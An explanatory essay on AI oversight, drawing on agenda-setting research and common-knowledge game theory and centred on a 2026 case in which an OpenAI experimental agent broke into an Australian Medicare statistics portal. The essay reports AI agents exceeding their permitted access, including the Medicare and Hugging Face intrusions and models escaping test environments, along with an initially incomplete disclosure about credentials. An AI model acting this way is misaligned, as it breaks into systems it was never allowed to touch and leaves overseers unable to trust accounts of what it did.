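# How shared facts and trust in institutions affect the oversight of AI

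## What AI oversight is and what it needs people to know and believe

AI oversight means watching, judging, limiting and correcting AI systems and the organisations that build them. Legislatures write the rules, regulators apply them, and courts settle disputes about them. Independent evaluators test models or review developers' safety claims. Journalists, researchers, customers and voters also take part, mostly by noticing problems and complaining about them. Much of this work concerns frontier developers, the few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, that train the most capable models.

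Some overseers can compel a developer to act, while others can only advise. According to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*, Australia's National AI Plan dropped earlier proposals for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI and relied on existing privacy, consumer and workplace law. The plan set up an AI Safety Institute with A$30 million to monitor harms and advise on regulation, but gave it no statutory powers. In July 2026 the government added an Office of AI to oversee the design of national standards. But two months later Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, said in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* that "we have no federal oversight of AI models".

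### Five steps

Oversight has five steps, whoever does it: noticing a problem, interpreting it, deciding what to do, acting, and correcting the action if it proves wrong. Each step takes some knowledge and some trust.

People need access to evidence of a problem in an AI system to notice it. The first signs are often in logs on the developer's own computers, so outsiders depend on the developer to check the logs and report what it finds, or they learn of the problem when they see the damage. A company or employee who reports a fault has to believe that the recipient will use the report fairly, and the recipient has to believe the report enough to spend time on it.

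To interpret the problem, overseers have to establish what caused it, how far it went and whether it could happen again elsewhere. Hardly anyone can do this alone, so people rely on epistemic infrastructure, meaning the institutions and systems through which a society produces, checks, spreads and stores knowledge, such as science, news, official statistics and courts. Institutional trust is relying on an institution whose work one cannot check. An institution is trustworthy if it deserves that trust by being competent, honest and accountable, whether or not people actually trust it. People who trust a careless regulator will miss its mistakes, while those who distrust a careful one may ignore warnings they ought to heed.

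To make a decision, overseers need to know what powers they have, what drawbacks each option has and how others will respond. They also need legitimacy, which means that people believe the institution has the right to decide, even when they dislike the decision. For example, a company that loses a court case may change its product because it accepts the court's right to rule, even though it disagrees with the ruling. Acting on a decision then depends on credibility, the degree to which people believe an institution's statements and commitments. A developer that expects no penalty has less reason to obey. Correcting mistakes requires evidence of what the action achieved and a record of the reasons for it, both available to people who are free to criticise. Overseers will also find it easier to admit a mistake if the public does not treat every admission as proof of incompetence.

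In practice the steps overlap, and later ones lead back to earlier ones. The order still matters, because people can't decide anything about an event they haven't noticed.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. The model was working as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps with tools such as web access. Its task, according to the company statement reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The agent had difficulty finding the figure and, after failing to get non-public data from one health agency, moved on to a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the public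 health insurance programme. There it found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password.

This happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian eastern time, according to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Accounts that give 18 June presumably use American time. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed. In July OpenAI learned that its agents had also broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and it began searching its records of earlier runs. By 12 August its security team had documented the Medicare intrusion.

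OpenAI wrote to Services Australia on 10 September. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reported that the company later attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month. Marles said that Altman did not mention the breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that draws on Guardian reporting.

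OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 am to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They opened it nearly 36 hours later. After the weekend, on 15 September, the agency confirmed that the flaw was real and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber-intelligence agency. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September.

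News of the breach took three months to reach Albanese's office. Nobody noticed the breach for about eight weeks, OpenAI then knew about it for about four weeks before telling the government, and the news took another nine days to reach his office. Albanese had reason to complain about OpenAI's delay, but a legal deadline for reporting would shorten only that part of the three months.

The interpretation also went wrong. OpenAI's email was about a "security vulnerability", the ordinary term for a flaw that needs repair, and Services Australia's staff seem to have treated it as one, first checking whether the flaw existed. OpenAI also wrote in the email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, the passwords and keys that open computer systems. But its public statement at the end of September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The first account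 the government received of the intrusion therefore came from OpenAI, which had the most to lose, and was wrong, or at least incomplete, about a fact that directly affected whether other systems were at risk.

Nobody has claimed that the agent reached patients' records, but people who accepted the same facts still differed over how serious the incident was. Albanese called the breach "unacceptable" in September, and in November he called it "minor" in terms of personal privacy. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*, that it looked like "a significant escalation in seriousness" from similar incidents. I see no contradiction, because Albanese was judging the harm done while Chiodo was judging how the system behaved.

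The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and on 10 November it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. They include considering mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, protections for those who report, and a possible offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Albanese also promised a regulator with the power to impose significant penalties, under legislation planned for 2027. The breach only partly explains this response, because the government was already preparing AI laws and toughening its language before the news broke, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

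Whether OpenAI's agent broke existing law remains untested. Chiodo urged policymakers to consider enforcing their existing laws against computer intrusion. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* describes the agent as having broken no current law, but it also reports that the federal police told a parliamentary inquiry they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

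Most of the response so far has been voluntary. OpenAI cut off live internet access in the research environments concerned, expanded its monitoring and paused training that involves tool use for its most capable models. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, both OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report such breaches, and acknowledged that for now they could choose whether to do so.

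Such a duty may achieve less than its supporters hope. Services Australia already has to notify the privacy regulator of serious breaches of personal data. It reported 165 between 2018–19 and 2024–25, but 117 of those reports came at least 50 days after it learned of the breach, according to the federal audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. OpenAI, which had no duty to report, took about four weeks. The two kinds of incident differ, but the audit suggests that a legal deadline may not produce prompt reports.

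Correction has hardly begun, and the government has made it harder by publishing the review's recommendations without its findings. Outsiders cannot tell whether the 18 measures address what went wrong. Much of what they know about events inside government during the nine days comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister tabled in parliament in November after Senator Fatima Payman asked for them.

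### Epistemic security

The Medicare case depends on a few dozen people and one inbox, but researchers have asked the same kind of question about whole societies. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) starts from the premise that a democracy needs reliable information to coordinate action in a crisis. It examines epistemic security, a society's ability to protect the processes for producing, distributing, acquiring and assessing reliable information. Seger's *Exploring epistemic security* illustrates the absence of this security with a text message that warns of a nuclear strike on the nearest city. The recipient's first thought is that the message may be fake, and there is no real way of knowing.

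Seger and colleagues name four threats:

- Adversaries and blunderers interfere with the flow of information, the first on purpose and the second by mistake.
- There is more information than people can attend to, so important facts go unseen.
- Insular communities form, whose members dismiss what outsiders tell them.
- Technologies that carry and produce information make it harder to judge whether a source deserves trust.

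Three of the four items on the list appear in the Medicare case. OpenAI blundered in what it wrote and where it sent it, the email sat in an inbox that nobody was watching, and the agency had to work out whether to believe it. Insular communities played no visible part. The longest delays arose because the evidence was in a private company's records, a cause that fits none of the four well. Nobody looked for the evidence for eight weeks, and nobody outside the company could see it for another four. Overseers of AI often need information like this that has never circulated, while the list deals mainly with information that has.

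The list also rests on judgement more than measurement. Seger and colleagues developed their analysis in workshops by working through invented but plausible crises. This is a reasonable way to find weak points, but it cannot show how common each one is or which does the most damage. They warn against treating the threats as a "laundry list" with a narrow fix for each, because the problems interact. In Australia, for example, a reporting deadline for developers would do limited good if the reports still went to an inbox that staff opened once a day.

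Higgins and Martin, writing for the British think tank Demos in October 2025, instead identify three functions that a democracy needs: verification, deliberation and accountability. Roughly, verification covers the first two steps of oversight, deliberation the third, and accountability the last two. The five steps are more useful for finding where oversight failed in a particular case, because they separate noticing a problem from understanding it, and acting from correcting the action.

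### Does the necessary level rise?

In *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (GCR stands for "global catastrophic risk"), Seger (2023) focuses on the level of epistemic security that a society needs in order to prepare for the risks it faces or respond to them. If this threshold rises while the actual level stays the same, a society that used to cope will stop coping, even though its newspapers, agencies and schools have not deteriorated. Seger does not claim that the present state is especially dire or that the threats will grow much worse. She has since applied the concern to financial panic, in *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (2026).

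Speed is the easiest part of this to check. In November Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said that the time between someone detecting a software flaw and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. These are a politician's round figures, but even if they are far off, the trend supports Seger. The same daily check of the inbox that is adequate when attackers need two years is too slow when they need ten hours.

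A good objection is that neither the threshold nor the level a society has reached has a unit of measurement. Without independent measures of both, one can explain any failure afterwards by saying that the threshold had passed the level, which rules nothing out. Response times are a partial substitute, since one can compare how fast a danger moves with how fast news of it travels, but they don't measure whether people believed or understood the news.

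Safer design can also lower the level of epistemic security that oversight requires. When OpenAI cut its research models off from the live internet, it reduced the number of intrusions that people would have to detect and report, and that others would have to believe had happened. Someone still has to verify that the developer has done what it says.

Danger can also raise the level. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because the Hugging Face breach had prompted it to look, and Australia is planning a regulator partly because of what OpenAI found. Societies can learn this way when the early failures are small enough to survive. Seger is concerned with catastrophes, after which a society may not get a second chance, so this objection weakens her argument about ordinary incidents but leaves it mostly intact for the worst ones.

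The hardest question is whose knowledge counts. For the first three months of the Medicare affair, the Australian public's beliefs made no difference because it had no part in the chain. A few better-informed officials would have been enough to speed things up. The nuclear warning, by contrast, fails unless millions of people believe it within minutes. Seger's threshold is therefore several thresholds, which need not rise together. AI incidents like the Medicare affair most urgently need a short, quick chain between developers and officials. Wider public belief matters more once a government wants to pass a law, keep it in force and have people obey it.

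## How public attention leads overseers to act

For most of the Medicare affair, officials did nothing because they did not know about the breach. But officials also don't act on many problems they do know about. A legislator may hear of dozens of dangers in a week and have time for only two or three. The choice depends partly on salience, meaning how prominent an issue is in public attention compared with others.

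### From news to action

The American economist Herbert Simon argued in a 1971 essay that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so attention grows scarcer as information grows more plentiful. Governments constantly face this limit. A committee can hold only so many hearings in a session, and if it adds one on AI, it has to drop or delay something else.

Newsrooms, like officials, can attend to only some issues, so issues compete for coverage before they compete for officials' time. In 1972, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw published the study that started agenda-setting theory. They had asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most in the 1968 presidential campaign, and the voters' ranking closely matched the emphasis each issue got in the news. According to the theory, news coverage influences which issues people think about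 more than it influences their opinions on those issues. The match alone cannot show whether coverage shaped voters' priorities or the reverse, since editors also try to guess what their audience cares about.

*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) lists four reasons officials may respond to coverage. Citizens who see a story may lobby their representatives. Politicians may act because helping brings good publicity. Officials may take the coverage as a sign that the public already cares, or the coverage may itself make the public care more. Officials can act before any voter contacts them, because they can guess what voters will hold against them at the next election.

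In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones describe how policy changes little for long periods while a small circle of specialists, companies and officials handles an issue. When the issue gains public attention, other committees, courts and local governments take it up, and policy changes a great deal within a few years. In nuclear power, one of their main cases, promoters and sympathetic regulators set policy until much of the American public came to see the technology as dangerous. Public attention soon moves elsewhere, but the laws and agencies created in response tend to stay. A few weeks of alarm can therefore affect policy for decades if people create such laws or agencies before attention fades.

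### Four natural experiments

Publicity has come before official action in many cases, but it is hard to tell whether the publicity caused the action. A severe problem attracts both journalists and officials, and politicians sometimes tip off reporters about matters on which they already plan to act. Economists address this difficulty with natural experiments, in which an outside event changes the amount of coverage but is unrelated to the problem itself.

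Eisensee and Strömberg examined about 5,000 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002. The US government's foreign disaster office sent relief to about a fifth of them, and the main television networks covered about a tenth on the evening news. In May 1999, a storm in India killed 278 people the same day a student shot and wounded six classmates near Atlanta. The networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims got no American relief. A year earlier, in a week with less news, the networks had covered an Indian storm of similar size, and the US ambassador declared it a disaster two days later.

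Two storms are too few to prove anything, so the researchers measured competition for airtime across the whole period by recording whether the Olympic Games fell in the days after a disaster and how many minutes news bulletins gave to their top three stories. After adjusting for the season and the year, neither has any obvious connection with how badly a foreign country needs help. A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. When the top three stories took up an extra 2.4 minutes, the chance of coverage fell by 4 points and the chance of relief by 3.

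On average, news coverage modestly raises the chance of relief, by at most about 16 percentage points. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate a larger effect, around 70 points with a standard error of 25, for borderline disasters that reach the news only on a slow day. The difference makes sense, because coverage has less effect when a disaster is certain to bring relief regardless of other news, as the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami was.

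The method assumes that the Olympics affect relief only by crowding out other news. If officials were watching the Games instead of reading cables, the estimate would be too high. Reassuringly, Eisensee and Strömberg got similar results after they dropped the politically charged Games and the busiest third of each year's news. But with the Olympics as the only source of variation, their estimate for borderline cases is 110 percentage points, and a probability can't rise by more than 100. Sampling error or distracted officials could explain that figure, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

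Snyder and Strömberg (2010), in *Press Coverage and Political Accountability*, studied how press coverage affects how hard members of the US House of Representatives work. A newspaper writes more about a member when most of its readers live in that member's district. In some places, such as big cities on state borders, newspaper markets match districts poorly for reasons that have little to do with the member, as the blog post *Information and accountability* explains. Where the match was poor, voters were less likely to recall their representative's name, and representatives testified less often at congressional hearings. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the data covered 161 newspapers and about 385 districts between 1991 and 2002, and members with coverage testified at almost 50% more hearings. Those members also won more federal money for their districts. These results are evidence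 of effort that local voters can see and reward, but that effort may or may not produce good policy for the country.

The other two experiments concern newspaper closures. Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020) found in *Financing dies in darkness* that after a newspaper closes, local governments pay 5 to 11 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more to borrow, which costs about $650,000 per bond issue. Government wages and deficits also rise. Borrowing costs did not rise in the same way in neighbouring areas that kept their news coverage, according to *Local News Shortage Leads to $1.1 Billion in Extra Borrowing Costs*, a summary of the research by the campaign group Rebuild Local News. This suggests that failing local economies don't explain both the closures and the higher borrowing costs.

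*When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) found that after a local newspaper closed, violations at the local facilities of listed firms rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%. It found no sign that economic conditions or local levels of fraud explained the increases. Penalties rose more than violations, which suggests that the offences became more serious, although regulators may also have punished them harder. The true increase could be bigger, because the figures cover only violations that came to light, and regulators may find fewer of them without a local paper.

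Journalists quoted in *When the Headlines Fade, the Story Goes On* said that national newspapers, financial analysts and rating agencies do some of the monitoring that local papers used to do. The closure studies measure the effect that remains after any such replacement, so they understate the effect of local reporting where nobody else is watching and overstate it where somebody else could take over.

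### What carries over to AI

None of these experiments involved AI. The disaster study comes closest, because AI incidents also compete with other news, and officials must also decide whether to spend time on them. Its result for borderline cases probably transfers best. Officials would respond to an AI system that killed thousands of people however much other news there was, and they wouldn't respond to a trivial fault. Coverage should matter most in cases like the Medicare breach, which did little harm but was alarming behavior for a machine.

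Governments can usually provide disaster relief much faster than they can make new rules on AI. For most of the period that Eisensee and Strömberg studied, an American ambassador could declare a disaster and release up to $25,000 within days, from an office that existed for that purpose. New rules on AI usually need a bill, a majority and months of drafting, and public attention may fade before they are finished. Attention therefore probably leads to action faster when officials already have the necessary powers than when legislators have to create them.

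Disasters are also visible, unlike the Medicare breach in its first weeks. Journalists can draw attention to an AI incident only after a developer discloses it, an insider leaks it or a victim notices it.

The studies of local newspapers apply to some AI questions better than others. The national and technical press covers OpenAI every day, so the closure of a local paper should make little difference to how the company trains its models. It could make more difference to how a city's police use facial recognition, or to the terms on which a county approves a data centre. State legislators are a worrying case because they write many American AI laws but, according to Political Science Now, few voters know who they are.

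Journalists also cover some kinds of harm more than others. Eisensee and Strömberg calculated that a drought has to kill 40,000 people for every one killed by a volcano to have the same chance of coverage on American television. Fetzer and Garg (2025) analysed 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries and found that they also favoured earthquakes, accidents and wildfires over floods, droughts and extreme heat. By analogy, an AI agent that breaks into a government server will get more attention than software that wrongly refuses benefits to a few people every day for years, even if the refusals do more damage.

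Healy and Malhotra (2009) found that American voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, 2021). They also estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of later damage. Much of AI oversight is preparedness, such as testing models before release, monitoring them in use and planning for failures. Politicians who fund this work can expect little credit when it succeeds, because voters don't see the failures it prevented.

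### How much attention AI gets

By 2026, Americans had strong opinions about at least one part of the AI industry, its data centres. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 64% of respondents said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. In both Gallup and Economist/YouGov polls, at least 71% opposed having a data centre nearby. Opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first three months of the year.

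However, people can have strong opinions about AI without making it a priority when they vote. Someone who opposes a data centre may still choose a representative based on prices or health care. Polls that ask only whether people are worried about AI therefore can't show where it ranks among voters' issues. To measure salience, pollsters have to make people choose between issues, for instance by asking which single problem facing the country is the most important. After the midterm elections, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy group, ran a headline in its *AI Safety Newsletter* saying the results favoured candidates who backed AI regulation. Election results are more relevant than levels of concern, since votes have consequences that survey answers lack, but these candidates may have won for other reasons.

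The Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026, an international survey, found that 10% of people now use AI chatbots for news every week, up from 7%, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. Among active users, 44% trust AI-generated news, and only 4% regularly click through to the original sources. Other sources still shape what most people pay attention to.

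If the share of people who get news from chatbots keeps growing, officials may find it harder to tell what voters have learned. A minister can look at the front page or the evening bulletin and infer what voters have just learned, but cannot see millions of private conversations with chatbots. Publishers also earn little from readers who never visit their sites, and American local newspapers had already lost nearly half their circulation in two decades, as Heese and colleagues note. Both effects are plausible, but the natural experiments all concern newspapers and television, so they don't show whether politicians respond to chatbot news in the same way.

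### The surge of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked for three years on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told Axios, in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that he had left two months before his shares would have vested, which made it harder to dismiss the warning as a sales pitch. The post had over 115 million views within about a day and over 170 million a week later.

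Coxon's warning was not new. Jan Leike's resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in two days, by Lichtenberg's count. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, some of them far more senior than Coxon, signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of pacing development. Ghaffary (2026) notes in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that such predictions had circulated for years and that people had often dismissed them as marketing.

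Several things had changed by September. Opposition to data centres had become a majority view in February and March. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems, which PBS recalled when it covered the resignation. Researchers still at Anthropic, including Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, publicly agreed with Coxon. One incident can make the next more newsworthy. Eisensee and Strömberg found a comparable pattern in disaster news, where the networks were about 7 percentage points more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days.

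Luck may also have played a part. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, and they keep hearing it because others find it plausible. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the number of views has no bearing on whether Coxon was right. An overseer who treats it as evidence of danger is mistaken, since it is good evidence only of what constituents will ask about.

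Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* reports that two parents approached Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, at his daughter's hockey game to ask what was going on with AI. The head of a company that sells compliance software for medical devices said that about half of his customers had raised worries about AI that week, and his staff decided to review all their risk-management systems. Attention rose further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*.

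### What officials did, and why

Politicians reacted within days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action. They proposed a special session, a select committee on AI, a compulsory "kill switch" and a pause on advanced AI, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). But the House had four working days left before the November election, and its Republican leaders showed no hurry. The Speaker planned to bring one related bill to the floor the following week, but it dealt only with data centres, on which voters already had firm views.

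Public attention almost certainly led members of Congress to make their statements. They named Coxon, answered him directly and spoke within hours or days, while similar warnings that reached far fewer people had brought no comparable reaction. The comparison is imperfect because the summer's incidents had also made officials more willing to listen.

The case that public attention led to the actions that followed is weaker. Soon after the surge, the United States and China began a dialogue on AI (by 29 September) and six AI companies signed an accord with the White House (by 13 October), according to headlines from the Center for AI Safety. However, Trump's meeting with the Chinese leadership was already scheduled, with AI safety on the agenda, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*, and state visits take more than a fortnight to arrange. The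 announcement that Sam Altman and other technology executives would attend the state dinner came nine days after Coxon's post, according to The Irish Times' *'A lot of 'em can't even spell AI'* (2026). The surge may have affected the guest list or the urgency of the talks without causing the talks themselves.

The White House accord could also have come from the July incidents, the employees' letter or other pressures that month, such as the nationwide protests against data centres listed in the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Separating these causes would require a comparable AI warning that happened to come in a week full of other news, such as during the Olympics, and a single surge of attention doesn't provide that comparison. The newsletter *Understanding AI* expected no federal AI law before the new year.

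Some of the firmest official action had come earlier and more quietly, from officials who used the influence they already had over AI companies and did not wait for 100 million people to read a post. In June the US government told Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of what they could do in cyberattacks. It lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 on 30 June, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, while officials assessed the model. It opened GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*.

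### Whether quiet is better

These restrictions suggest that overseers might do better with less attention. Without an audience, experts can negotiate over technical details, change their minds more easily and avoid promising dramatic action on a short deadline. Events in September showed some of the problems that arise under public attention. Coxon himself warned that proposals for a national kill switch would soon be obsolete, because the switch could not reach an AI system that had spread across the internet, according to Mint's *'They want to slow down'*. One senior Democrat told Solender that people who brought extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility.

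Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) gives the best-known reason to be wary of this argument. Culpepper compared the politics of corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Voters paid little attention to takeover rules, and organised managers generally got the rules they wanted. The managers knew the subject better than legislators, lobbied steadily and often sat on the informal committees that drafted the rules. Their advantage shrank on issues that voters followed closely, such as executive pay, because politicians then risked more by deferring to them.

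Frontier developers have the same advantages, perhaps to a greater degree, because they hold much of the evidence about their own models. When an issue gets little public attention, the experts involved often work for them. But managers in Culpepper's cases largely agreed about takeovers, while AI companies disagree about how much regulation they want, and national-security officials form an organised interest of their own. That may explain how the government could restrict Fable 5 without a public outcry. Expecting it to act without one is riskier where no powerful agency opposes the companies, as with errors in hiring software.

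Attention to one AI risk need not reduce people's concern about another. SciTechDaily's *Today's AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025) describes three online experiments that University of Zurich researchers ran with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat made participants more afraid of catastrophe, but they remained more worried about present harms such as bias and job losses. Committee time is limited, however, so a select committee that spends its autumn on extinction risk will have less time to examine hiring software.

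## Why overseers need to know what others know

Public attention may be enough to make one official act, but some measures work only if several officials act together. If one regulator suspends an AI model on its own, the developer may sue and keep running the model from another country. Each regulator therefore wants to know what the others will do. They can all end up waiting for each other, even if they have the same evidence and privately want to stop the model.

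### Common knowledge

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, knows that the others know that they know it, and so on without end. The philosopher David Lewis analysed common knowledge in *Convention* (1969) to explain how people keep to arrangements such as driving on one side of the road. On his account, people need a public event that gives them all reason to believe the fact and to believe that the others have noticed it. When a fire alarm rings during a meeting, it immediately becomes common knowledge because everyone in the room hears it and can tell that the others do too. They don't have to think through the endless list of who knows what, which nobody could do.

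The game theorist Robert Aumann defined common knowledge mathematically in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). Each person's information rules out some possible states of the world. Consider a chain of states that starts from the true one, where each next state is one that somebody could not rule out if the previous state were true. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every state that such a chain can reach, so even a doubt many steps along a chain prevents common knowledge.

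Michael Chwe, a political scientist, argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that rulers hold coronations and parades partly because people in a crowd can see each other watching. A subject who learns about the new king from a private letter does not find out whether the neighbours will obey him. Chwe found a similar pattern in American television advertising. Companies whose products people buy partly because others buy them tended to advertise on the most popular programmes, and paid more per viewer to do so. They may have had other reasons, but such companies gain more from an advertisement when its viewers know that many others are watching.

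X displays a view count beside each post, so a member of Congress who read Jacob Coxon's resignation post could assume that colleagues, reporters and voters had seen it too. The AI company employees' letter in July also let people know what others had seen, but on a smaller scale, since each signatory could read the other names. Unlike the list of signatures, the view count did not show how many readers agreed.

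### The electronic mail game

Ariel Rubinstein showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) how badly coordination can fail when two people fall just short of common knowledge. Each of two players chooses between a safe action and a risky one. In the usual situation, both should play safe. In a rarer one, both gain if they take the risk together, but a player who takes it alone loses more than each would have gained. Only the first player learns which situation they are in.

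If the situation is special, the first player's computer automatically sends a message to the second player's. The second computer automatically confirms receipt, the first confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small chance of being lost, say 1%, and the exchange stops when one is. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer sent and chooses an action.

If the second player has received nothing, either the situation is ordinary or the first message went missing. The ordinary situation is much more likely, so the second player plays safe.

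Now suppose the first player's computer sent one message and got no reply. Either the message went missing, which had a 1% chance of happening, or it arrived and the reply went missing, which had a slightly smaller chance (99% of 1%). The second player is therefore just over 50% likely to have received nothing, in which case they will play safe. The risk isn't worth taking at those odds, so the first player plays safe too, despite knowing that the situation is special.

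The second player, after sending one reply and hearing nothing more, faces the same odds about the first player and makes the same choice. This reasoning holds for any number of messages. Even after 17 messages, when both players know that the situation is special and each knows that the other knows, perfectly logical players still do nothing.

Rubinstein doubted that real people would hold back at that point. Kyle Thomas and colleagues tested a related choice in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014). Participants could work alone for a sure sum or try to work together for a larger one. They were more willing to try working together when they heard of the opportunity over a loudspeaker than when messengers told them privately, even if the messengers also reported what the partner knew. So people respond to publicity, probably without counting the layers of who knows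 what others know. The participants were playing for small sums, though, and nobody has run the experiment on regulators.

The endless confirmations also cause much of the failure to coordinate. If the computers sent only one message and each player expected the other to act on it, the players would succeed 99% of the time. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proved more generally in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (1989) that people can act together despite some doubt if everyone is confident enough of the fact, confident enough that the others are confident, and so on. The confidence they need depends on what they stand to gain and lose.

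### Three regulators and one warning

Suppose three regulators can each suspend a dangerous model. For each regulator, suspending is worth 4 if the other two also suspend and −8 if either doesn't, while waiting is worth 0. (These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.) If p is the chance that both of the others suspend, suspending is worth 4p − 8(1 − p) on average, which is better than waiting only when p is greater than 2/3.

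A research institute emails all three regulators a warning about the model. A regulator who has read it thinks each of the other two independently has a 90% chance of having read it, and expects anyone who has read it to suspend. The chance that both others will suspend is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. Suspending is worth 1.72 on average, so the regulator suspends.

But a regulator can read a warning and not believe it. If each of the others must also accept the warning, again with a chance of 90%, the chance that both have read and accepted it falls to 0.81 × 0.81, or about 0.66. That is just under the break-even point of 2/3, so suspending the model now has a slightly negative expected value and nobody acts. There is a 53% chance that all three regulators have read and accepted the warning and still leave a dangerous model running.

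Now suppose the institute presents the same warning at a meeting that all three regulators attend. Each can see that the other two have heard it and doubts only whether they accept it. The chance that both do is back to 0.81, so the regulators suspend the model. They have learned nothing new about the model, only that the others heard the warning. If they also say at the meeting that they accept the warning, and believe one another, the chance is close to 1.

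A public announcement makes joint action possible but does not guarantee it. If each regulator expects the others to wait even after hearing the announcement, each is right to wait too. An announcement that includes a plan, such as suspending the model at noon on Monday, should therefore work better than one that only describes the danger. Regulators can agree on such a plan in advance through a crisis protocol.

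Publicity can also backfire. If the meeting turned the model's safety into a partisan dispute, and each regulator's chance of accepting the warning fell from 90% to 80%, the chance that both others suspend the model would be 64% and it would stay in use. But regulators who rely on the same experts tend to accept or reject a warning together, so one who accepts it can be more confident about the others than these figures suggest.

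Overseers can also reduce what a regulator loses if it acts and the others don't. If that loss were 2 instead of 8, each regulator would need only a one-in-three chance that the others would act. An order that takes effect only once all three have signed it would remove the risk of going first. Some overseers can act alone, as the US government did in June when it restricted Anthropic's models without any other country's agreement.

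### Agreeing on what counts as a violation

Barry Weingast applied similar reasoning to rulers in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997). In his model, a ruler who wants to abuse power faces two groups of citizens. If both resist, the ruler loses power. If only one does, it fails and is worse off for trying. The ruler can therefore take from one group and share the proceeds with the other, giving it a reason not to resist. The groups may also disagree about where the ruler's rights end. Weingast concluded that limits on the ruler hold only when both groups agree on what counts as a violation and each will resist a violation against the other. A constitution can help them agree by stating what the ruler may not do.

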